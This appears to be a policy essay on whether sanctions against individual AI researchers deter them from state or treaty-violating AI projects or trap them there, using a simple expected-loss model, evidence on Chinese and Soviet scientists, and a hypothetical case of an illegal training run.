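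Sanctions may have little effect on senior staff at Chinese AI laboratories who need official approval to travel abroad. They are well paid, speak English and could find work in many countries, so on paper they have as much to lose as Yandex's founder. But he had already emigrated, and their position is closer to that of Iran's weapons scientists, to whom foreign travel bans seem to have made little difference.

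The ban may even help her government. Beijing wants to keep its best AI researchers, but restrictions on leaving are unpopular with them. If the United States refuses them entry first, Chinese officials can block fewer departures themselves, and the researchers will blame the United States. Officials who want to hold a researcher's passport can also cite Meng's arrest and say they are protecting the researcher. That argument would be stronger if the United States started listing or indicting people like her.

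For young researchers, the American rule is the obstacle. Chinese officials have little reason to stop Wei from leaving at 22, because he has not yet done anything that makes him strategically important. If he stays in China, trains at Beihang and becomes a leading researcher at DeepSeek, Proclamation 10043 would not stop an American company from sponsoring him for an H-1B visa, but by then he would need the Chinese government's approval to leave.

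The United States closes its universities to some Chinese graduates during the years when they could most easily leave China. This may be worthwhile if many of them would have taken sensitive knowledge home. But if some would have stayed in America, the policy gives China researchers it might otherwise have lost, and China's later restrictions on leaving make that hard to reverse.

Some people still have much to lose from an American ban despite these controls. Researchers approved for short trips may want to attend a conference in the United States or visit a child at college there. Chinese citizens working in Europe or Singapore do not need permission to leave China because they are already abroad. An engineer whom Chinese officials have not yet noticed may have a year or two to leave if another country will admit her.

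## Does the threat deter AI researchers or push them into state projects?

Supporters of individual sanctions think AI researchers will turn down a forbidden project because being sanctioned would shut them out of so many good jobs abroad. Critics reply that sanctions also block the job offers that might later have led a researcher to leave the project. On this view, the more foreign employers want a researcher, the more sanctioning her helps the state she works for.

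Both arguments can be true of the same person, because the threat of sanctions can deter her before she joins a state project, and the sanctions themselves can make it hard for her to leave once a government has listed her.

### A simple model of the choice

Mei, an invented engineer of 27, has two job offers in Hangzhou. One is from a state-backed AI project that foreign governments have barred, and the other is from an ordinary software company. Her choice depends on four numbers:

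- G is how much more the barred project is worth to her than the other job, counting pay, equipment and interest.
- V is how much she would gain by moving abroad later.
- q is the chance that she would actually move, given her own wishes, foreign visa rules and her government's permission.
- p is the chance that a foreign government lists her if she joins.

If a listing would end her hopes of moving, joining costs her p × q × V on average. The threat deters her if

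p × q × V > G.

Suppose a researcher would gain 20 (G) from joining a state project, would lose 200 (V) if sanctions stopped her from moving abroad, and has a 0.3 chance (p) of being listed. If her chance of otherwise moving abroad (q) is 0.4, her expected loss is 0.3 × 0.4 × 200 = 24, which is more than 20, so she turns the project down. If an exit ban cuts q to 0.05, her expected loss is only 3, and she joins. Listing more people would not change her mind, because even if p were 1, her expected loss would be only 10. With p at 0.3, the threat deters her only if q is more than one in three.

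A p of 0.3 is probably too high. In 2019 the United States listed 14 people over Iran's weapons research body, SPND, a number equal to about 1% of its staff. If p were 0.01, Mei's expected loss would be 0.8 even with the higher q. She would then stay away only if she overestimated the risk or feared the informal penalties that can affect unlisted people.

Suppose Mei joins anyway and a foreign government lists her. Before the listing, she would have left for an offer from London, since she would have gained 200 and given up 20. Now she cannot take the offer, and her only alternative is the software company, which is worth 20 less to her than staying. Her employer also has less reason to treat her well.

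The table compares the deterrent with the trap by showing how many of 100 hypothetical engineers are still working on the project at the end. The engineers differ only in G, which is spread evenly between 0 and 60, and they leave the project only for a job abroad.

| Chance of moving abroad (q) | No sanctions | Sanctions announced in advance | Sanctions without warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60 | 43 | 72 |
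| 0.05 | 95 | 92 | 97 |

When q is 0.4, a threat announced in advance keeps away the 40 engineers whose G is below 24. Foreign governments list 18 of the 60 who join, and those 18 stay. About 17 of the other 42 eventually move abroad, which leaves 43. If governments list people without warning, all 100 join, 30 end up on a list, and 28 of the other 70 move abroad. The project then keeps 72 engineers, 12 more than if no government had done anything. (The next intake would have seen what happened, so even a surprise might deter people later.)

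When q is 0.05, sanctions do little to deter engineers or push them into state projects. Engineers who could never have left have little to fear from being listed, and a listing cannot trap them much more than they already are.

The model assumes that a listing closes every foreign country. If the United States alone listed Mei, and she could still take a job in Singapore worth 120 to her, she would lose 80 instead of 200. Her expected loss would be 9.6, which is too little to deter her, but she would still be able to work abroad after being listed. The model also leaves out patriotism, fear and pressure from officials, any of which could outweigh the factors it includes.

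### How likely are AI researchers to move abroad?

Nobody has measured q directly, but several studies record where AI researchers trained and where they work now. The Paulson Institute, an American think tank, traced 675 researchers who had papers at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, using the country of their first degree as a rough guide to origin. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that 56% of those with Chinese first degrees were studying or working at US institutions, and 37% at Chinese ones. So q was probably high for very able Chinese students in the 2010s, though American training may have helped some of them get into the conference.

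When the institute repeated its study for 2022, researchers of Chinese origin had risen from 29% of the sample to nearly half. The share working at Chinese institutions had risen from 11% to 28%, while the share at American ones had fallen from 59% to 42%. The second study did not include the proportion of Chinese-trained researchers who had gone to America, but it can be roughly estimated. According to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, 38% of the top researchers at US organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. That is about 16% of the whole sample, or about a third of everyone in it with a Chinese first degree. The same calculation for 2019 gives roughly the 56% published for that year.

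Most of those who had already moved to America stayed. Of the 675 authors in 2019, 100 had first degrees from Chinese universities and worked or studied at US institutions. Sheehan and Zhuang looked them up in 2025 and found 87 still at US institutions, ten at Chinese ones and three elsewhere. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI in 2023.

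The pattern is different at DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory. The Hoover Institution (2026) studied the 356 people credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers and found affiliations for 271 of them. Of these, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, as had ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers. Eighty authors had been at an American institution at some point, and most of them are now in China.

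The Hoover Institution also reports that 70.3% of DeepSeek's internationally mobile authors ended up in China, and treats this as a sign that America fails to keep the researchers it trains. But a sample of people who wrote papers for a Chinese company will include many who went back to China and few who stayed in America. The DeepSeek sample is therefore better than the NeurIPS sample for studying who builds Chinese models, but worse for estimating how many researchers leave America.

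Past experience abroad is also an imperfect guide to q. An engineer who has never left China may get foreign offers after helping to build a famous model. A colleague with an American doctorate may have the contacts to find a job in the United States quickly but lack the official approval he needs to travel. By May 2026, China had imposed this approval requirement on some AI researchers at private companies, which probably lowered q at DeepSeek more than any lack of foreign experience did.

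### Qian Xuesen and the returning scientists of the 1950s

Critics of pressure on scientists often cite Qian Xuesen, who left China for the United States in 1935. He earned a doctorate at the California Institute of Technology, became a professor and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1950 American officials suspected him of being a communist and withdrew his security clearance. They then kept him in the country until 1955, when they sent him to China. He became the first director of the Fifth Academy, the defence ministry's missile research organisation.

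Qian had not joined a forbidden project, and no resignation would have satisfied his accusers. In the model's terms, he had already moved abroad, and the US government took V away from him whatever he did. His case is good evidence that a government can lose a brilliant engineer to a rival by making his life unbearable, but weak evidence about a threat that a researcher can avoid by turning down a job.

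Qian was also not typical of the Chinese scientists who went home. *Migrating Minds* (Fu, Jiang and Lan, 2025) reports that more than 1,800 students and scholars returned to China from the United States between 1949 and 1958. Ten of the 23 people whom China later honoured for their work on its nuclear weapons and satellites were returnees with American graduate degrees. To find out why people went back, Fu and colleagues studied 1,165 Chinese scientists and engineers who earned American doctorates between 1945 and 1958, of whom 345 returned.

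They found that Chinese recruitment mattered more than most kinds of American hostility. Underground members of the Communist Party had founded an association of Chinese scientists in the United States, which held seminars, circulated news from home and urged members to return. Each additional association member near a graduate's university raised the graduate's yearly chance of returning by about 0.3 percentage points, or 3.6% of the usual rate. If each member added the same amount, an average branch of about 28 members roughly doubled that chance. Members in the graduate's own field had more than four times as much influence as those in other fields.

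Fu and colleagues measured anti-communist pressure by whether a congressional committee had summoned anyone from the university that year. This crude measure would miss most of the fear that Qian's treatment caused in other laboratories. Still, their result makes it hard to argue that these scientists went home only because of American suspicion.

The United States also tried an exit ban after the Korean War began in 1950, forbidding Chinese students of science and engineering to return to mainland China. When it lifted the ban in late 1954, a second wave left. The ban had delayed their departure, but many of them still wanted to return. The wave ended only when China began persecuting intellectuals in the late 1950s.

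### Did the China Initiative drive scientists out?

Researchers have better data on the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department started in 2018 to stop economic espionage and formally ended in 2022. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2022) reports that it mostly pursued academics of Chinese origin for failing to disclose Chinese ties on grant applications. Officials publicly investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged about two dozen. They arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021 and dropped all charges a year later, by which time his laboratory had closed.

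Xie and colleagues used a database of scientific papers to find people with Chinese surnames who first published in the United States and later moved to an institution abroad. SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a brief from a Stanford research centre, reports that 900 of these scientists left in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021, and that departures rose by 75% after the initiative began. The share going to China rose from 48% to 67%, which would mean about 430 people in 2010 and 1,750 in 2021.

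The initiative probably caused only part of this increase. The number of junior scientists returning to China was already four to five times its 2005–2010 level by 2018, and in most fields it reached five to six times that level by 2021. Chinese universities were spending more and hiring aggressively throughout, and the pandemic disrupted the last two years of the data. Xie and colleagues also acknowledge that returnees are very few compared with all the scientists of Chinese origin in America.

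In their survey of 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Junior faculty were much more likely than senior faculty to consider going abroad. But the respondents were volunteers, not a random sample, and Xie and colleagues warn that the likely biases exaggerate the harm. Researchers who think about leaving may also stay, and 89% of respondents said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

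The effect on scientists' output is easier to measure. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, began asking universities to investigate undisclosed foreign funding. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 American life scientists who had collaborators in China to 78,086 whose foreign collaborators were all in other countries. After 2018, the first group's output of biomedical papers fell by about 2% relative to the second, and citations to their papers fell by about 10%. The two groups had followed similar trends before the investigations, which makes a causal effect more plausible. Jia and colleagues also found signs that scientists with Chinese ties became more likely to leave the United States, though few did.

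The initiative hurt Chinese research too, lowering the average quality of papers by Chinese researchers with American ties, according to *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-authors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2024). But each scientist who moves to China may improve the research of people already there. SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* found that working with a returnee raised the citation-based quality of local colleagues' research by about 8% in the same year and 15% three years later. The most productive scientists probably attract the best collaborators anyway, so some of that gain may not be due to the returnees.

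This evidence suggests that pressure can make some people leave America, but those who leave do not necessarily join state projects. Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist who ran a research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, returned to China after the initiative began and now heads an AI institute at Peking University. Of the ten AI researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who had returned by 2025, five had become professors, two had founded companies and two had taken senior jobs at technology firms. None of those jobs is obviously part of a project that a government would want to bar, although Chinese officials could later ask any of these people for help.

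The outflow may have grown recently. *In the race to attract the world's smartest minds, China is gaining* (McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong, 2025) counted at least 85 scientists who had left US jobs for Chinese institutions since the start of 2024, including more than half a dozen AI experts. *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports more than a dozen prominent departures so far in 2026. These tallies do not include people who stayed or moved the other way, and cuts to US research budgets may explain some of the recent moves.

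### Paying weapons scientists to do other work

Governments can also make a forbidden job less attractive by improving the alternatives. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its weapons scientists lost much of their pay, and Western governments feared that Iran, Iraq or North Korea would hire them. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid these scientists to do civilian research. A similar centre later opened in Kyiv.

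GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes how the funding worked. Scientists proposed a project through their institute and government, American officials chose which to fund, and the centre paid the scientists directly into their bank accounts. Senior scientists earned $20 to $22 a day, tax-free, when the average Russian wage was about $4 a day. About 6,500 senior scientists worked on American-funded projects in 2000. The centres estimated that there were 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists, so the projects employed about 9% to 22% of them that year.

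To find out whether such grants worked, Ball and Gerber surveyed Russian physicists, chemists and biologists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* reports that 21% of the more than 600 respondents, from 20 institutes, said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. The share was 12% among those who had received Western grants and 25% among those who had not.

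That is a large difference, but the grants may not have caused all of it. Scientists with good English and friends in Germany were more likely to win Western grants, and probably had less reason to consider working in North Korea anyway. Rejected applicants would make a better comparison group, since they had also wanted Western money, but the 25% figure combines them with people who had never applied. The Russian atomic energy ministry also kept the survey out of its institutes, which employed many of the scientists of most concern. The State Department paid for the survey through the programme being evaluated.

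Ganguli (2017), in *Saving Soviet Science*, provides stronger evidence that grants can change careers. The financier George Soros funded grants for more than 28,000 Soviet scientists, using a formula to decide eligibility. Ganguli compared scientists just above and just below the cut-off, who should otherwise have been similar. The grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the cut-off and made them significantly more likely to stay in science. Modest payments can therefore keep scientists in research when their salaries have collapsed, though Ganguli did not study whether the grants kept anyone out of weapons work.

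Grants did not necessarily stop scientists from doing weapons work at home. Three-quarters of the senior scientists on American-funded projects in 2000 spent four and a half months or less on them, which would have earned them at most about $2,000. Auditors could not check what they did for the rest of the year. The National Academies noted that most scientists funded by the Moscow centre still worked at weapons institutes and might be spending some of their time on weapons research. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) found that the US Energy Department had overstated the progress of a similar programme.

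In the model, a grant reduces G, which can make a threat sufficient where it would fail alone. When an exit ban cuts Mei's q to 0.05, her expected loss from a listing is only 3, far below her G of 20. If someone offers her civilian work worth 18 more than the software job, G falls to 2, and she turns down the barred project.

A foreign government is unlikely to make such an offer to AI researchers in China. Their industry has not collapsed, and $20 a day would not interest them. The Russian government approved each project, but Beijing would probably not let Washington pay Chinese engineers to avoid Chinese laboratories. However, China's technology companies may already provide the alternative. An engineer who turns down a military AI project can still earn a good salary working on a shopping app or a chatbot. Her G is therefore likely to be small, unless foreign governments also bar the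 private laboratories and leave her with only dull work.

### Suspicion of a whole nationality

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, an export control letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's employees in the United States. The order reportedly followed a warning that researchers had found a way round the models' safeguards and could use them to find and exploit software flaws.

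Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later, in a second letter, the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, certain trusted partners and those partners' foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5 and not for Fable 5. By the end of June, a customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Mayer Brown called the worldwide requirement unprecedented. The department had previously held that using software remotely was not an export, and a bill then before Congress would have given it power over remote access.

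Nobody has shown that any engineer left Anthropic because of the order, and two weeks is a short time. But a Canadian, a Korean and a Chinese engineer all lost access to the models their own company made, and none could have avoided it by behaving differently. For a researcher in Beijing deciding whether to move to California, V includes being able to do the job when she gets there, so V is smaller if an official letter can stop her overnight.

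This kind of suspicion can weaken individual sanctions. Suppose new restrictions on all Chinese researchers cut Mei's chance of moving abroad from 0.4 to 0.2. Her expected loss from a listing then falls from 24 to 12, which is less than the 20 she would gain from the barred project, so she joins even though the threat of a listing hasn't changed. A government that wants such threats to work therefore has an interest in welcoming the researchers who heed them.

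There is evidence that suspicion affects even people whom no government has accused of anything. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) used public CVs to follow 129,223 people who started doctorates between 2008 and 2019. After 2016, students with Chinese names became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes, compared with similar students. Those who did come became 4% less likely to stay after graduating. Many chose other English-speaking countries instead.

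The timing and spread of these changes suggest that formal rules were not the main cause. The data end before the 2020 visa rule (Proclamation 10043), and many of the effects began before the China Initiative. Flynn and colleagues found similar effects among ethnically Chinese scientists from third countries and among people whose names suggested they were probably Chinese-American. Applications and enrolments from China fell more in Republican-leaning states. The researchers conclude that people were reacting to perceived hostility, though inferring ethnicity from names will have produced some mistakes.

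Listing one person is legally quite different from restricting a nationality, but in practice the two can be hard to tell apart. The NIH investigations concerned individuals, and universities had disclosed 214 cases by July 2021. Yet Jia and colleagues found lower citations across most institutions, with no clear difference between universities with known investigations and the rest.

Researchers' reactions seem to have depended partly on why they thought they were being punished. In the study of life scientists, Asian and non-Asian researchers with Chinese collaborators suffered similar overall declines, which suggests that many were reacting to the risk of working with China. But citations to NIH-funded papers fell further for the Asian researchers, and several of the 12 scientists Jia and colleagues interviewed felt that their Chinese heritage had brought them extra scrutiny. If a government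 listed ten Chinese engineers without explaining what they had done, thousands of others might reasonably conclude that the ten were listed for being Chinese.

These studies are nearly all about universities, and company researchers may react differently. Flynn and colleagues cite another study, which found that US–China tensions made skilled Chinese immigrants in American companies work harder. Perhaps they felt a need to prove themselves.

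### Which researchers could a threat deter?

No government appears to have put a researcher on a sanctions list for building an AI model, so the evidence is all indirect. It suggests that the threat's effect varies a good deal with where people live and how senior they are.

The threat is most likely to deter researchers of Chinese origin who already live abroad. An engineer in California who is considering a job at a barred laboratory in Beijing is already living her outside option. If q is close to 1 and her other numbers match Mei's, any p above 0.1 would deter her. Arkady Volozh, the founder of Yandex, had already emigrated when the EU listed him, and he cut his ties with the Russian business. The 87 researchers who stayed in America also show how much many people value what they have there. The threat would be weaker against someone like Yang Zhilin, for whom G included the chance to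 found a company worth billions.

Senior staff at Chinese laboratories are much harder to deter, because they are the most likely to need official approval to travel. Their names are on the papers, so a foreign government could easily identify them, and p may be high. But even if p is 0.5, with q at 0.05 the expected loss is only 5, a quarter of G.

Many new graduates, by contrast, could still move abroad, but a government is unlikely to list a junior engineer whose name it does not know. If q is 0.5 and p is 0.01, the expected loss is 1. The informal penalties may deter these graduates more than the risk of a listing, as with potential recruits to SPND.

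The critics' argument that sanctions push researchers into state projects applies best to a smaller group of engineers. They already work on a project but are not yet important enough to need permission to travel, and they learn of the risk of sanctions only when a foreign government publishes their names. Some of DeepSeek's researchers with American experience may be among them. These researchers still have the contacts to find work abroad, but being sanctioned without warning would give them a reason to stay in China.

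## Who should be listed under an AI agreement, and on what terms?

Suppose the United States, China and dozens of other countries ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that chips perform). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes this limit. It contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably end in catastrophe.

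Tarn, a hypothetical company of 300 people in one of the smaller member countries, gets permission to train a model below the limit. It secretly trains a second model on 1,000 smuggled Nvidia H100 chips in a warehouse. At 40% of their top speed, these chips perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in three months, three times the limit. Inspectors find the warehouse, but Tarn's home government is proud of the company and refuses to prosecute anyone. Other governments then have to decide whom to list.

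| | What they knew | What they controlled | How hard to replace | What a listing would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Everything, and she lied to inspectors | Budget, staff and whether to go ahead | Fairly hard | Foreign shares, deals and travel |
| Research lead | The size of the run and that it was secret | The training method and the team | Very hard | Job offers abroad, co-authors, conferences |
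| Junior engineer | That her code ran on a large cluster | One part of the data pipeline | Easy | Most of the career she hoped for |
| Investor | That Tarn wanted $40 million for "extra computing" | The next round of funding | Easy, if others will invest | Dollar accounts and other investments |
| Chip broker | That the named buyer was false | The supply of chips | Fairly easy | Banks and freight companies |

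The chief executive is the clearest case for a listing. She could have cancelled the training run, and she can still offer to hand over the model in return for being taken off the list.

The research lead is nearly as responsible, but listing him could keep him at Tarn. Losing him would set the company back more than losing anyone else, and a listing would end the foreign job offers that might have drawn him away. If the aim is to prevent a third model, a government would do better to warn him privately and list him only if he stays.

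A listing would damage the chip broker's business, which depends on banks and shippers. He knew he was lying about who would get the chips, even if he did not know what they were for.

The investor is harder to judge. At the 2025 price Scher and colleagues give, 1,000 H100s would cost about $31 million, so a careful investor would have asked where Tarn was putting them. But failing to ask is less serious than joining a secret project. A private warning might be enough, since he can refuse to fund Tarn again and has other investments to protect.

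Listing the junior engineer would cost her a great deal and barely slow Tarn down. She would be more useful as a witness.

### What the draft treaties say about individuals

No treaty in force would cover Tarn's breach. The only binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention, and it creates no obligations specific to general-purpose models, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

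One article of the MIRI draft authorises "protective actions" against anyone who tries to build superintelligence, from cyberattacks to air strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, countries must first try milder steps, including economic sanctions, "asset restrictions" and "visa bans". The article does not specify whose assets or visas, so a government could apply it to the chief executive, ministers who protected Tarn, or all 300 employees.

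The article also sets no standard of proof, time limit or procedure for removal for these milder steps. Its rules on force are stricter. A country that takes a protective action must publish its purpose and the conditions for ending it, and the treaty's governing council then reviews the action. The research lead might therefore never learn how to end his visa ban, even though Tarn would learn what it had to do to stop an attack on its warehouse.

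Elsewhere in the draft, researchers are mostly the responsibility of their own governments. Each country must penalise people who do banned research on its territory. American and Chinese officials may interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics, and officials may keep track of where they work. An earlier version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also allows officials to monitor their whereabouts. Both versions suggest in a footnote that countries might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. If a government like Tarn's declines to punish anyone, both versions provide only for measures against the country or the project itself.

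Other proposals contain even less about individuals. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would have governments report any individual or group they suspect of building highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council. The draft provides no penalties of its own. The Council could order sanctions that bind every country, as it did for Iran, but any permanent member could veto a listing. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) discusses sanctions only as a response to violations by states.

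A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 would use prison instead. It would ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who try to violate or get round the bans, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. It does not distinguish between executives and staff. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Even if it passed, American prosecutors could not try Tarn's staff unless they could arrest them.

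### Executives only, or staff as well?

Listing only executives has practical advantages. Their names are public, they make the main decisions, and hundreds of engineers who did nothing wrong would not have to worry about their visas. PAIPA, a US trade secrets law, already lets the president list chief executives and directors because of their positions.

But a company could get round such a rule by appointing a figurehead, and the research lead would be safe as long as he stayed off the board. The two American bills on model extraction avoid this problem by covering any foreign person, whatever their job, but they leave officials to work out who did what.

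It is difficult to establish who did what in a large team. Scher and colleagues counted 470 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 to Google's Gemini 1.5 and 199 to DeepSeek-V3. Such lists seldom show who chose the size of the model and who cleaned the data. A secret project would publish no list at all, so investigators would need access logs, messages and witnesses, most of them inside a country whose government does not want to help.

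Even good investigators would make many mistakes if they started with the staff list. Suppose that ten of Tarn's 300 employees directed or concealed the secret run, and that investigators judge each employee correctly 95% of the time. They would list nine or ten of the guilty and 14 or 15 of the other 290, so more than half of the people they listed would be innocent.

Investigators would make fewer mistakes if they first identified who made the decisions behind a breach, such as approving a warehouse lease, signing a false declaration to inspectors or setting the length of a training run. A rule that covers anyone who authorised, directed or hid the breach would not depend on job titles. It would apply to a research lead who made such decisions but not to an engineer who didn't.

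### What should a government have to prove?

A government could list people just for working at Tarn. This would require little evidence, and it would give every employee a reason to find out what the company is doing. But most of Tarn's staff worked on the approved model and were never asked to do anything illegal, so they could not have avoided a listing by refusing illegal work.

Requiring proof of knowledge protects people who didn't know what they were working on, but it also encourages secrecy. Tarn could divide the work so that only three people understood the whole project. The usual solution is to also cover people who should have known, as PAIPA does.

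This test is less clear for a computing limit than for a stolen file. In one week, Tarn's 1,000 chips perform about 2.4 × 10²³ operations, less than a quarter of the limit. An engineer who joined for a week and saw every chip in use could not tell that the run was illegal unless she also knew how long it would last. If she had been told that the chips were in a warehouse, she might have wondered why.

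The limit could also change. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body can change it immediately for up to 30 days in an urgent case, so a legal run might suddenly become illegal. However, the draft also lets researchers ask the technical body what counts as restricted research. Governments could agree not to list anyone who had asked and followed the answer. If a research lead asked and then ignored the answer, that would be good evidence that he acted knowingly.

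*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues for strict liability, without proof of knowledge or intent, when AI developers create systemic risks, along with group liability through corporate governance. The paper deals with crimes that AI agents commit, where it may be impossible to find a human who intended the harm. Strict liability makes sense for Tarn as a company, which could have counted its own chips. It is much less convincing for individual employees on a sanctions list, because no court checks the evidence before the penalty begins.

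The MIRI draft contains a presumption that could cause similar trouble. Any unauthorised development that breaks the training rules "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence, which saves inspectors a long argument about Tarn's motives. But if a government used the same presumption to list people, it could treat the junior engineer as someone trying to build superintelligence, even though she had never heard anyone at work mention it.

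### Warnings and time limits

Warning people before listing them gives them a chance to leave while they still have somewhere to go. A letter to Tarn's research lead might give him 60 days to resign and confirm that he would not be listed if he did.

Sending the same letter to the broker would be a mistake, because he could empty his accounts and register a new company within the week. A warning is also risky during a run. If Tarn were one month into its three-month run, 60 days' notice would give it enough time to finish. Governments could immediately freeze the broker's and the chief executive's assets and warn the employees, though the sudden freeze would prompt everybody else to start deleting messages.

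A general warning has fewer drawbacks. Before any breach, the agreement could state that people who direct or conceal an illegal run may be listed, and specify what evidence would count. Tarn's staff would then know the risk when they took the work, and inspectors would not have to reveal an investigation.

Finke considers time limits for a whole agreement, not for individuals. An end date is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but developers can prepare for the agreement's restrictions to lapse, and lobbyists know when to apply pressure.

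If the research lead's listing expired after two years unless officials renewed it with fresh evidence, he could plan around that date, and he would not stay listed just because officials forgot him. But a chief executive with enough money at home could wait two years without changing anything, so a short limit suits employees better than owners. It would make more sense to tie her removal from the list to something she can do, such as surrendering the model and the chips.

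### People who leave or report the breach

Delisting people after they leave has worked, at least on paper, for Yandex's founder and three people from the spyware business Intellexa. Governments could make such removals more predictable by publishing the conditions. Tarn's research lead might have to resign, give up his access to the company's systems, stop advising former colleagues and agree to a yearly interview. The employment checks in the MIRI draft would help verify that he had met these conditions.

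He could cheat by accepting pay from a front company for "consulting" or by taking the training method to another secret project. Officials could make removal provisional for a year or two and list him again if he did either. They should be more cautious about demanding that he denounce Tarn in public, because his family may still live under a government that is proud of it.

People who report a breach need protection as well as removal from the sanctions list. The MIRI draft protects employees, contractors, suppliers and others who give credible information in good faith, and their at-risk relatives. It bans retaliation by dismissal, blacklisting, prosecution, visa cancellation or restrictions on movement, and cancels any confidentiality agreement that would prevent a report. It also requires member countries to offer these people asylum and safe travel documents.

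Scher and colleagues cite two American precedents for such offers. A 1949 law allowed up to 100 defectors a year to enter with their immediate families, and a 1992 law provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union. A guaranteed visa might influence the junior engineer more than any threat, if her own government lets her travel. If it does not, she can still use the draft's confidential reporting channel, but she would face most of the risk at home.

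The draft does not settle what happens to someone who reports a breach that he helped to commit. If the research lead designed the secret run and then reported it to the inspectors, governments could not punish him for reporting it, but they could arguably still list him for the run itself. That risk would give him a strong reason to stay quiet, although he knows more than anyone else who might come forward.

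Competition authorities face a similar problem with price-fixing, and many offer immunity to the first company that confesses. The same offer to Tarn's staff would make each of the ten people who ran the project worry that one of the others would report it first. The offer might let a guilty person escape punishment, and critics would reasonably object if that person were the chief executive. Governments could exclude whoever ordered the breach but keep the offer open to the research lead.

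Some staff might not need much persuading. Cappelletti reports that several current employees of leading AI companies endorsed the Sanders bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. People with those views would presumably be uncomfortable on a secret project, though a company might avoid assigning them to one.

### Exemptions for safety research and scientific exchange

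The MIRI draft allows exceptions to its training limits for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that its technical body considers safe. It also leaves research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, unrestricted. These exceptions cover activities rather than people, so if Tarn's research lead were on the US sanctions list and discovered a good way to detect deception in AI models, they would not let a colleague in Boston help him test it.

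An exemption would help other countries as well as the listed person, because safety findings are useful everywhere, including in countries that have banned his company. Foreign colleagues are also the people most likely to hear that a project has gone wrong, or to tell him about a job elsewhere. Most of them will stop writing to him if every contact requires a lawyer.

A listed researcher could describe almost anything as safety work, because safety research overlaps with ordinary AI research. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and testing it properly may require a powerful model and many chips. The MIRI draft also forbids countries from supporting banned research by teaching, publishing or helping people to collaborate, so a vague exemption for "science" would conflict with it.

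A narrow exemption for safety work is easier to defend. It could cover finished papers, reports of dangerous model behaviour, security warnings and attendance at safety meetings, but not joint training runs or lent computing time. Governments could issue it as a general licence on the day of the listing, so that a researcher who has found a dangerous flaw does not have to wait months for a specific licence to tell anyone about it.

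### Listing people for political reasons

Any power to list people for AI work could also be used against people who regulate AI. On 23 December 2025, the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the US because of their work against online hate speech and disinformation. TechRepublic's *US Imposes Visa Bans on Five Europeans* names them as Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner; Imran Ahmed of the Centre for Countering Digital Hate; Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index; and Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of the German group HateAid.

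The department did not have to show that any of them had broken a law. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Department of State imposes visa sanctions on individuals for alleged online censorship* identifies the legal basis as a provision on people whose entry could have "potentially serious adverse foreign policy consequences". A statement quoted in Mitchell's *Trump Bars Global Censorship Agents From Entering US* (2025) concedes that their conduct "may have been legal" in their own countries.

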